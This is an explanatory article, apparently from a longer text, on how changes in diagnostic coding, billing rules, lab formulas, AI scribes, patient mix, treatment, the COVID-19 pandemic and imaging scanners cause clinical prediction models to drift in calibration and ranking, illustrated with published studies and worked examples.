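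The COVID-19 code introduced in April 2020 was harder to handle because the disease was also new. Suppose a model from 2019 predicts death and has a weight for viral pneumonia. If a coder records COVID-19 alongside viral pneumonia, the prediction is the same as for any other viral pneumonia. If COVID-19 is the patient's only code, the prediction is the same as for a person with no diagnosis. The hospital could translate the new code into an old one, such as influenza, but the model would then apply the risk of influenza. Retraining has to wait until enough patients with the code have died or recovered.

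Coders may also ignore new codes. ICD-10 has about 30 times as many codes for inflammatory arthritis as ICD-9 had, but Justin Zhu of Yale University told The Hospitalist that between 2015 and 2021 coders mostly used 10 to 20 of them and rarely used the other 380 or 400. The official list of new codes is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's inputs will change, and a hospital learns more by counting the codes its coders use.

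### Coders learn to use the detail

ICD-10 has separate codes for pain in the left knee and pain in the right knee, which ICD-9 did not. If the doctor's note doesn't mention the side, the coder has to use a third code, for an unspecified knee. As doctors and coders got used to ICD-10, they recorded the side more often. *Have ICD-10 Coding Practices Changed Since 2015?* (Borsi, 2019), a conference presentation from IBM Watson Health, reports that this kind of detail increased by 7.0% for knee pain, 8.4% for shoulder pain, 8.9% for hip pain and 9.7% for limb pain. Borsi calls these increases "learning curves".

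The corresponding figure, however, fell by 3.7% for osteoarthritis and by 10.8% for one group of type 2 diabetes codes. Among heart failure admissions, *Models for Heart Failure Admissions and Admission Rates, 2016 through 2018* found that many of the declining codes were for "unspecified" types of heart disease, although total admissions rose from 5.39 million to 5.69 million.

These changes matter to a model because an "unspecified" code carries information about the visit as well as the disease. It may mean that the doctor was in a hurry or was seeing the patient for the first time. As coders become more precise, the vague code goes to a different mix of patients, and the weight the model learned for it goes out of date. Grouping the left, right and unspecified codes together removes the problem, provided the side doesn't matter to the prediction. Borsi recommends such groups but advises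 validating them. He also recommends selecting the inputs again as part of regular retraining.

### When the code is also the outcome

Codes often define the outcome as well as the inputs. To train a sepsis model, a developer has to know which past patients had sepsis, but reading several hundred thousand charts is impractical. Developers usually count a patient as septic if the record contains a sepsis code. The model then learns to predict the code, and the developer tests it against the same code. If coders start to assign the code more readily, P(Y | X) changes even though the disease has not.

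*Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* used national data for 2002–2018 and found that the use of explicit codes, which name sepsis, was fairly stable until 2011 and then tripled in seven years. This rise began before the switch to ICD-10 and before federal guidelines on sepsis appeared, so neither can have started it. The count of severe sepsis, however, rose at the switch to ICD-10.

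Sepsis itself is unlikely to have become three times as common in seven years, but the codes alone cannot rule that out. A count from clinical data doesn't depend on coders. It includes patients who have both signs of a suspected infection, such as blood cultures and antibiotics, and measurements that show failing organs. Such a count can also drift, since a hospital that measures lactate in more patients will find more abnormal results. But if the codes triple and the clinical count hardly changes, a change in coding is the more likely explanation. Code-based counts also differ from one another. The same paper cites a US study of admissions in 2009–2014 in which criteria for severe sepsis identified more patients than the explicit codes did.

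A hypothetical emergency department shows how this affects a test of a model. In both 2011 and 2018, 60 of its 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model raises 60 alerts, 45 of them for patients with sepsis. Coders give the sepsis code to 20 of the 60 patients with sepsis in 2011 and to all 60 in 2018.

| | 2011, if coders pick septic patients at random | 2011, if coders pick the sickest | 2018 |
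|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Patients with the code | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Alerts for patients with the code | 15 | 19 | 45 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 75% | 95% | 75% |
| Share of alerts that count as correct | 25% | 32% | 75% |

The model and the patients are the same throughout. If the hospital used to assign the code only to the sickest patients, who are the easiest to recognise, the model's sensitivity appears to fall from 95% to 75%. The hospital may then retrain a model that works as well as before. In both versions, the alerts appear to become far more accurate. The predicted risks also look too low in 2018, because the model was trained when a third as many patients had the code.

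### An insurer stops paying for a code

Insurers can change how doctors use a code from one day to the next. American doctors bill with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes. Ten of these codes stood for consultations, in which one doctor asks another for an opinion, and five of the ten were for hospital inpatients. Ji and colleagues studied many outcomes, including whether a patient would have one of these five codes in the next three months.

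Between 2018 and 2019, the frequency of this outcome fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. It fell from 7.5% to 1.8% among patients with congestive heart failure, and from 3.5% to 1.2% among those with narrowed coronary arteries. The two conditions were about as common as before. Taken literally, the codes would mean that hospitals had largely stopped seeking specialist advice about heart patients.

The explanation was a payment rule. Among members of Medicare plans, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65, the frequency of inpatient consultations fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Among everyone else, it was 0.4% in both years. Heart failure appeared in nearly 2% of the Medicare records and in fewer than 0.1% of the others. The model had no input for insurance type, so heart failure had partly served as a sign of Medicare membership, and the rule made that sign misleading.

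Ji and colleagues date the rule to March 2018, but the payers' own documents give different dates. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives 1 January 2010 for the traditional public programme in its *Questions and Answers on Reporting Physician Consultation Services*, and lets Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run, set their own policy. Independence Blue Cross, a Medicare Advantage insurer that supplied data for the study, stopped paying for the ten codes on 1 August 2018, according to its *Changes to reimbursement of consultation codes for Medicare Advantage* (2018).

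The August date fits the data well. The study's Medicare group was in plans of this type, and Independence Blue Cross (2020) did not plan to apply the same rule to its commercial members until April 2020, which would explain why their rate did not move. The August date also implies that the drop was steeper than it appears in the yearly figures. About half of the three-month follow-up time for 2018 came after 1 August. If the rate was 0.4% in that half, it must have been about 2.2% in the other half to give an average of 1.3%.

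The consultations probably continued under other codes. Independence Blue Cross' *Reimbursement position for consultation codes (Medicare Advantage)* (2018) told doctors to bill an ordinary visit instead, such as an initial hospital visit, and said the insurer would deny claims with the old codes. There was no table of equivalents. CMS acknowledged that the two lowest levels of inpatient consultation had no exact match among the codes for initial hospital visits, and it told its auditors to expect more initial hospital visits. A model that used these visits as an input would also have received more of them, for no medical reason.

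The effect on the ranking was modest. On patients from 2019, the 2018 model had an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.760 for a newly trained one. Ji and colleagues tried to correct the old model by multiplying the predicted risks of heart-failure patients by 0.23 and those of patients with narrowed coronary arteries by 0.33, roughly matching the fall in each group's rate. This lowered the AUROC to 0.712, which they suspect was due to complex interactions with the other inputs.

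Payment rules can change the care patients receive as well as how it is coded. In the same data, the share of patients who received nursing care within three months rose from 0.35% to 0.89% in 2016. Among those who had recently left a nursing facility, it rose from 16% to 55%. Ji and colleagues suggest that hospitals facing penalties for readmissions may have sent sicker patients to nursing facilities. If so, the increase reflects a real change in care.

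### A new formula for kidney function

Laboratories estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when they fail. A formula turns the creatinine level and the patient's age and sex into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A value below 60 corresponds to stage 3 kidney disease. The older formula is called MDRD and its successor CKD-EPI, after the research groups behind them. For a woman with a creatinine level c above 0.7 milligrams per decilitre, and without the adjustment for race that both formulas then had, they are:

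MDRD: eGFR = 175 × c^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742

CKD-EPI (2009): eGFR = 144 × (c ÷ 0.7)^−1.209 × 0.993^age

A 60-year-old woman with a creatinine level of 1.0 has an eGFR of 57 by MDRD and 61 by CKD-EPI. Her blood is the same, but only the older formula puts her below 60. (Creatinine measurements also have errors of their own, which are a separate problem.)

In Ji and colleagues' data, the larger problem was how results were labelled. The database stored results from the two formulas, MDRD and CKD-EPI, as different measurements and also divided them by the adjustment for race. "eGFR below 60" was therefore six outcomes, each with its own model. Many laboratories switched from MDRD to CKD-EPI between 2017 and 2018. A model trained on 2017 data to predict a low MDRD result could correctly identify a patient with failing kidneys in 2018, but if the laboratory now reported the low value under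 CKD-EPI, the prediction counted as a false alarm. The 2017 CKD-EPI model, trained on results from the few laboratories that had switched early, missed many of the low CKD-EPI results in 2018.

Ji and colleagues detected a shift in four of the six outcomes. They then merged all six into one, which a patient has if any of the formulas gives a value below 60. The frequency of the merged outcome stayed between 2.5% and 3.1% over the years. The 2017 and 2018 models both reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on patients from 2018, so there was no longer a reason to replace the older one. Merging doesn't help the 60-year-old woman, whose status still depends on the formula, and the variation within that range could include a small effect of this kind. The same problem may recur with the 2021 version of CKD-EPI, which doesn't adjust for race.

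### Telling a change in recording from a change in disease

Merging worked for kidney function because the old and new entries described the same thing. It would not work for consultations, because merging them with initial hospital visits would also count every ordinary admission. In such cases an analyst needs evidence that doesn't depend on those codes.

Prescriptions can help show whether a disease has become less common or is just being recorded less often. In Ji and colleagues' data, claims with common chronic diagnoses became less frequent in 2020, during the pandemic, while prescriptions for the same conditions increased. This happened with diabetes and metformin, high blood pressure and hydrochlorothiazide, and high cholesterol and two statins. Diabetes had evidently not become less common. Patients were skipping the routine visits at which a doctor would have recorded it, but they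 were still taking their tablets. A model that used only recent diagnosis codes would have classed many of them as healthier than they were.

However, prescribing has its own trends. Ji and colleagues note that health systems began to offer a low-cost heart scan in June 2019, which may have led more people to take statins. They also note that another study found higher statin prescription rates in telemedicine visits than in in-person visits. So an increase in statin prescriptions in 2020 doesn't prove that high cholesterol was as common as before.

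It also helps to compare patients covered by a new rule with patients who aren't. The consultation rate fell in the Medicare plans but not in the others, which would be hard to explain by a change in medical practice. To make this comparison, someone has to know about the rule, or at least think of dividing patients by insurer.

Laboratory values and questionnaires can show whether patients given a code now are as ill as those given it in the past. If the number of patients with a kidney-disease code doubles and their creatinine levels are the same as before, the disease may have become more common, or coders may be recording cases they used to miss. Looking at patients without the code helps to distinguish these explanations. If many of them used to have high creatinine and few do now, coders are missing fewer cases.

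The most direct check is chart review, in which a trained reader decides from the notes whether the patient had the disease, whatever the code. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* describes an analysis of more than 30,000 Maryland discharge records from the nine months after the switch, in which manual review led to recommended coding changes in 16% of cases. Measuring a shift would require the same figure for an earlier period. Asking coders is no substitute, because their opinions conflict. In a telephone survey that the review also covers, 42 coding professionals thought that accuracy had fallen, by 13% on average, and 18 thought that it had risen, by 25%.

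### AI tools that write the notes

Chart review relies on notes that mean the same thing from year to year, but AI scribes are changing how notes are written. A scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. Some products also search a patient's history for possible diagnoses and suggest ICD-10 codes, according to a scan by ASPE, the planning office of the US health department. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), cites a survey in which the share of clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

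The largest reported increases in diagnoses are in *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025). At Texas Oncology, a group of cancer clinics, recorded diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with AI scribes. At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses in the categories that raise Medicare Advantage payments rose by 14% per visit, but that figure comes from the company that sells the scribe. If a model added 0.2 to the log-odds for each recorded diagnosis, the extra 1.1 diagnoses at Texas Oncology would raise the predicted odds by about a quarter. Since some doctors use a scribe and others don't, such an increase would also change how the model ranks patients within one hospital.

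Depression codes, by contrast, were less common at visits with an AI scribe. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in eastern Massachusetts. Notes by AI scribes were longer than notes without a scribe (about 13,600 characters against 7,900) and described more psychiatric symptoms, as scored by a language model. But 9% of the AI-scribed visits had a depression code, against 12% of visits in the same period with a human scribe or with none. Average scores on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, were the same in all groups.

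Part of the gap may have existed beforehand, because 17% of the AI group had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with about 20% of the others. After adjustment for earlier diagnoses and other characteristics, AI-scribed visits were still less likely than unscribed ones to lead to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant or a psychiatric referral (odds ratio 0.83). A prediction model would have rated these patients as more troubled than the rest if it used the text of the notes, but as less often depressed if it used the codes.

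Other studies measure the billed complexity of visits rather than the severity of disease. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* looked at six health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. The study had no comparison group, the billing rules for these visits changed in 2021, and the use of scribes grew quickly only towards the end of the period. Trilliant's earlier work found that one of the two higher-level codes for established patients had risen from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits in physicians' offices between 2018 and 2023. Much of the increase would probably have happened without AI.

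A study at the University of California, San Francisco did have a comparison group. It followed 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, from January 2023 to April 2025. The adopters' billed work, measured in the units Medicare uses to set payments, rose by 5.8%, and insurers did not deny more of their claims. TechTarget reports that the adopters also saw 2.8% more patients, so their billed work per visit rose by about 3%. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports a gain of $167 a month per clinician, which the hospital group associates with seeing more patients.

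Dai and his co-authors point out that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions, so the increases may reflect more accurate notes. Trilliant Health also favours this explanation. The increases may also reflect efforts to raise revenue. Dai and his co-authors note that at least one vendor advertises its scribe as a way to do this, and they warn of an arms race between hospitals and insurers. The unchanged denial rate at UCSF shows that the claims met the insurers' standards, but it doesn't prove that the patients had the conditions.

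Fuller records and inflated billing affect a model already in use in the same way, because both give the same patient more codes. Retraining should improve the model if the records are fuller, since the new codes describe patients better. If the billing is inflated, the codes carry less information than before, and retraining cannot recover what was lost.

The evidence is too limited to decide between them. GAO found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy and considers their effect on health spending uncertain. The evidence for more diagnoses per visit comes mainly from one group of cancer clinics and one vendor's report, and none of these studies tested a prediction model. Insurers are already reacting. According to Dai and colleagues, since October 2025 Cigna has automatically lowered many high-level visits by one level unless the notes clearly support the higher one. A visit's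 level in an insurer's data may therefore differ from its level in the hospital's records.

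## What happens when the patients and their treatment change?

A model can go out of date even if coders, insurers and laboratories work as before. A hospital's patients may get older, a disease may become rarer, or a new drug may prevent deaths that the model still predicts. These changes often happen together, but they produce different types of shift and affect a model's performance differently.

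### Patient mix, disease frequency and treatment

The mix of patients changes when a population ages, when people move into an area, or when doctors refer different patients. The examples in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* include an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices, and a celebrity's diagnosis that leads people with few or no symptoms to ask for tests. Such a change is covariate shift if the model's inputs include the characteristics that changed. If a model's inputs include age but not frailty, and family doctors start to refer frailer patients of the same age, the risk at each age rises, which is conditional shift for that model.

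Referral patterns can affect both the mix of patients and a model's performance. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and in 10% elsewhere. The diagnostic models had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. A model's AUROC could therefore change if its hospital becomes a referral centre, even if the model stays the same.

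A change in how often a disease occurs is label shift if the people who get it look the same as before. A bad influenza season is approximately label shift. Slower changes are harder to classify. Heart attacks may become rarer because fewer people smoke, which is covariate shift if smoking is an input to the model. They may also become rarer because more people take statins, which is conditional shift if statin use is not an input. An analyst cannot tell which of these happened from the number of heart attacks alone.

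Better treatment usually causes conditional shift, because it lowers the risk for patients with the same inputs. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is a well-documented case. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the beginning, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the model predicted 2.7 deaths for every one that occurred.

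Predicted and observed mortality diverged because the patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which raised the predictions, while fewer of them died. The researchers suggested that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate, so the change in treatment may have caused part of the change in patient mix. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

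A model can also cause this kind of shift. If staff act on a high predicted risk and prevent the outcome, the prediction looks wrong afterwards, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

### Why calibration can fail while the ranking survives

The AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, so a treatment that helps everyone to a similar degree hardly affects it. A treatment that doctors give only to high-risk patients can affect it more. Suppose a well-calibrated model divides patients into three equal-sized groups, and then a new drug arrives.

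| | Before the drug (and still predicted afterwards) | Drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter | Drug halves the risk of the high-risk group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group | 5% | 3.75% | 5% |
| Medium-risk group | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| High-risk group | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Average risk | 11.7% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

In both cases the average prediction is too high by about the same amount. The AUROC falls only in the last column, because the model still ranks the high-risk group above the medium-risk group even though their risks are now equal. Improvements in anaesthesia are closer to the middle column, which may be why EuroSCORE still ranked patients well.

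Miscalibration matters wherever a decision depends on the risk itself. If doctors offer the drug to patients whose predicted risk is above 9%, the medium-risk group in the middle column gets it because of an outdated estimate of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than ranking to changes of place and time.

### Kidney injury in American veterans

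Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in several types of model in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built seven models to predict a sudden loss of kidney function during a hospital stay, using 2003 admissions to Veterans Affairs hospitals across the United States. They then tested the unchanged models on admissions from each of the next nine years.

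All seven models kept their ability to rank patients by risk, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but came to overpredict that risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models and remained small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

Over the same years, the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If this had been pure label shift, every patient's odds would have fallen by about a fifth, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have had a true risk of about 17%. But the patients had also become older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. If these characteristics raised the predictions, the gap between predicted and true risk would have been wider than the fall in frequency alone implies. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction mainly to the falling rate of kidney injury. The differences between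 types of model coincided with conditional shift, a change in how strongly the inputs were associated with the outcome.

Machine learning models do not always drift less than regression. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), also compared models of death within 30 days of admission, and a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. A review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025), describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression was better calibrated on later patients than models made of decision trees. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low, was about 1 for logistic regression and 0.88 to 0.93 for the tree models.

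### Heart disease and stroke in England

The ranking does not always hold. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) used the records of 1.1 million people aged 35 or over in England, linked to hospital and death records. They picked a random date in each person's record and predicted heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease over the next five years.

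The study compared three kinds of model: established risk scores, random forests and a neural network called BEHRT. The risk scores, QRISK3, Framingham and ASSIGN, use inputs that experts chose, such as age, blood pressure and smoking. The researchers refitted these scores to the English data, so the results concern the choice of inputs rather than the published formulas. The random forests used the same inputs. BEHRT uses a patient's diagnoses, medications, tests and procedures in the order they happened.

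On randomly chosen patients from the same years and regions, BEHRT did best by a wide margin, with an AUROC for heart failure of 0.954, compared with 0.895 for QRISK3 and 0.897 for the random forest with QRISK3's inputs. When the researchers held back three regions in the north of England for testing, BEHRT still did best, but its AUROC fell the most, to 0.909, while both of the others fell to 0.883.

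The test over time used models trained on people whose start date was in 2000 or earlier. The models were tested on successive yearly cohorts up to 2010, with people from 1999–2000 as the reference. Every model's AUROC declined as the cohorts got later, more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. It declined more for BEHRT and the random forests than for the older scores. BEHRT remained the best, but on the later cohorts the random forests did no better than the scores that used the same inputs.

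Calibration also got worse, most of all for heart failure. BEHRT remained the best calibrated model. QRISK3 came second, well ahead of the others, although it did relatively poorly for people at high risk. Again, a regression model stayed better calibrated than random forests.

Li and colleagues found that, of the three diseases, only heart failure had changed substantially in incidence over the years, which may explain why it had the worst calibration. The inputs had hardly changed, apart from systolic blood pressure and smoking status. Since the ranking had still got worse, they suspect conditional shift.

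Two features of the data weaken this diagnosis. Smoking status was missing for 71% of people, so its shift could reflect changes in recording as well as in smoking. The researchers also excluded everyone who had no event and less than five years of follow-up, which removed about two thirds of those eligible for the heart-failure analysis. This inflates the incidence, because people who had an event stayed in however short their records were. If the share of short records varied from year to year, part of the trend in heart failure could be an artefact of this exclusion.

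Retraining every year kept changes in AUROC below 2% but barely improved calibration. Li and colleagues attribute this to the changing incidence. The delay in the data probably contributed too. A five-year outcome takes five years to observe, so a model for use in 2005 could be trained only on people whose five years had begun before 2000, and its predictions reflected the incidence of heart failure in an earlier period.

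Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) at Stanford found a different result for neural networks. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, they trained models on hospital patients from 2009–2012 and tested them on patients up to 2021. One of their networks had first learned to predict the next day's codes from millions of recorded events. On tasks where performance declined, models that used this network lost an average of 3% of their AUROC after five to nine years, while a logistic regression on counts of codes lost 7%.

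The Stanford regression used the codes for every kind of diagnosis, drug and test, while the QRISK3 regression uses about 20 inputs that experts selected. The English scores' performance may have declined slowly because their inputs were few and well chosen, rather than because their mathematics was simpler. That would agree with the intensive-care study by Nestor and colleagues, in which grouping the inputs by hand protected every type of model.

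Some models lose little performance over a decade. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The AUROC for predicting death ranged from 0.852 with the 2008 data to 0.881 with the 2013 data. The 2017 data gave 0.878, less than 0.03 above the 2008 result.

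### The Michigan sepsis alert

COVID-19 changed the patients, the frequency of disease and the treatment within weeks. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

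| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Part of the increase in the last row occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the figure only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), not 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by a third, so more patients than before had high scores.

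Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so whether these alerts were wrong is less clear than the usual account suggests. They note that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so an alert could identify a patient in danger. The alert could still be unhelpful, because many hospitals design their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infection.

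According to Guo and colleagues, an evaluation on Michigan patients from 2018–2019, before the pandemic, had already found that the model performed below expectations and raised many spurious alerts. The shutdown is therefore good evidence that the alert burden rose suddenly, but weaker evidence that the model's accuracy fell. Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, with large differences between institutions and, again, many false alerts.

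### Patients who stayed at home

Ji and colleagues used insurance claims to study changes outside the wards, comparing April to December 2020 with the same months of 2019. They trained a model to tell which year a patient's inputs came from, then tested each input the model used and found that 781 had changed in frequency.

Visits to doctors' offices and emergency departments fell, and telemedicine increased. Eye care, physiotherapy, screening mammograms, laboratory panels and chemotherapy became less frequent. Claims with common chronic diagnoses also fell, although prescriptions for the same diseases rose. Ji and colleagues class this as domain shift, which corresponds to acquisition shift because the same illness produced a different record.

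781 parts of the record changed, but that count doesn't measure how much harm the changes did. With data from more than a million people, even tiny differences are statistically significant. Better evidence of harm is that, of the 98 cases between 2015 and 2020 in which a newer model clearly outperformed the previous year's, 62 were in 2020.

In one of these cases, the share of people who had a colonoscopy within three months fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model had a higher AUROC on patients from 2020 than on those from 2019, so a hospital that tracked AUROC would have thought the model had improved. A model trained on 2020 data did much better still.

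A larger study followed a model in actual use. The Veterans Health Administration gives more than five million veterans a Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) evaluated the version trained on 2016 data, using scores from every December from 2016 to 2020. They treated the top tenth of scores as high risk, as several of the agency's programmes do. The share of these high-risk veterans who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,300 more false positives.

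The ranking had hardly changed. In both years, the top tenth contained 48% of the veterans who had the outcome. But the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0% of all veterans, while the average predicted risk stayed at 3.7%. Because the programme always selects a tenth of the veterans, a rarer outcome means more false positives. At the lower rate, the selected veterans who had the outcome made up 1.4% of all veterans (48% of 3.0%), or about 14% of those selected. The rarer outcome also helps to explain why removing the inputs that had shifted most and retraining the model did not reduce the drift.

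Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, and they associate the drift with the pandemic. Their yearly figures only partly support this. For scores from December 2019, the outcome rate had already fallen to 3.1% and the share of correct selections to 15.7%. The 90-day follow-up for those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to affect American hospitals, so something else probably caused much of the fall.

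### Do the pandemic years still distort models?

Models' predictions became less accurate even within the pandemic. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* (2026) tested a model on 1,618 patients in Barcelona. Across three waves, the average predicted risk of death rose from 18.1% to 23.5%, while actual mortality stayed at about 20%. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.79, a difference that could be due to chance.

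The evidence from later years depends on what the model predicts. Two models that estimate risk ranked cases about as well after the first pandemic years as before. In *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* (2026), a model of infections in rehabilitation patients was trained on data from 2018–2019, and its AUROC stayed at about 0.71 on patients from 2020–2025. Neither the infection rate nor the main inputs had changed significantly. In *Unraveling the drivers of leptospirosis risk in Thailand using machine learning* (2025), a model of this bacterial disease performed worst in 2021 but returned to its earlier level in 2022, with an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC measures only ranking, which tends to hold up better than other aspects of performance.

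Forecasts of how many patients will come have been less reliable, since they depend directly on how people behave. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) found that models trained before COVID-19 had considerably larger errors afterwards, though its data ended in 2022. In Taiwan, *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning* (2026) used data from 2008–2018 to train a model to forecast weekly hospital cases of a common childhood virus. The model predicted 2% too many cases for 2019 and 40% too many for 2019–2024 as a whole. A new model trained only on 2023 and most of 2024 predicted 8% too many cases for the last 11 weeks of 2024. However, that test was short, and the new model explained only 22% of the variation between weeks, compared with 84% for the old model in 2019.

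A model trained during the pandemic can also fail once conditions change. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* (2025) predicted which hospital infections would resist all available antibiotics. The AUROC was 0.92 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 data and 0.59 on 2024 data, when the share of resistant infections had fallen from 76% to 38%. A change in that share alone (label shift) would not have affected the AUROC, so either the infections also differed in other ways or the earlier figure was too optimistic. The 2024 test had only 60 cases, and the study cannot show that the pandemic caused the drop in AUROC.

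Leaving the pandemic years out of the training data can make forecasts worse. *Time-series-based forecasting of accident-related referrals to Maharaj Nakorn Chiang Mai Hospital* (2026), from northern Thailand, tested this in forecasts for 2023 and 2024. The average error was 39.8 referrals when the training data left out 2019–2022, and 19.0 when it kept those years but left out 2007–2010. The pandemic years were also the most recent, so removing them left the model with no data from the four years before the forecast period.

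## How do scanners from different makers change what a model sees?

When a hospital replaces a scanner, its models receive different images of the same patients. This is acquisition shift, as with the laboratory analyser that read 0.4 too high, but it is harder to undo because a new scanner changes nearly every pixel in an image, and no single number describes the difference.

### What differs between machines

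A digital X-ray starts as a measurement of how much radiation reached each point of a detector. The detector determines how much detail and noise the raw picture has, and the maker's software then adjusts brightness, contrast and sharpness. Makers do this in different ways, and X-ray images have no common scale, as *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) points out. (CT scans do have one, the Hounsfield unit, on which water is 0.)

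That study tested a model of breast density on the same mammograms from a Senograph scanner, processed in three ways. When the researchers scaled each image over its full range of values, the breast took up only a narrow band of greys, and the model's AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than chance. Cutting off values outside the range that radiologists use for display raised the AUROC to 0.80, and a correction for exposure raised it to 0.89.

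CT software uses a filter called a kernel to reconstruct each slice from raw measurements. A sharp kernel brings out edges and noise, and a soft one smooths both. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) links the choice of kernel to unstable measurements of lung nodules, and noise to missed nodules, especially small ones. The maker mattered less than the researchers had expected. A program that recognised kernels on scans from three makers did just as well on scans from a fourth, so changing the settings on one machine may alter a scan more than switching machines and keeping the same settings.

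Other kinds of image vary in their own ways:

- **Retinal scans.** Optical coherence tomography (OCT) builds a cross-section of the retina from reflected near-infrared light. Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *AA-OCTSeg*, list optics, scanning protocols and later processing as the main differences between devices.
- **Pathology slides.** A laboratory stains a thin slice of tissue before a scanner photographs it, so the colours depend on the staining protocol as well as the scanner.
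- **Ultrasound.** According to a review by Kumar and Blaivas (2026), *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, models trained on one maker's full-sized machines often lose several points of AUROC on handheld devices or another maker's images. Image quality also depends on the operator's skill and the patient's build, so the device may not explain the whole loss.

Most image models are convolutional networks, whose first layers consist of small filters that respond to edges and textures, including noise and sharpness. Training strengthens whichever filters reduce the error on the training images, whether they respond to the texture of lung tissue or to texture produced by the detector. If all the images come from one machine, the network has no examples of how another machine's images would differ. A network trained on images from several machines can learn to recognise each machine.

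### When the machine predicts the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well a network can recognise where an image comes from. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The network identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

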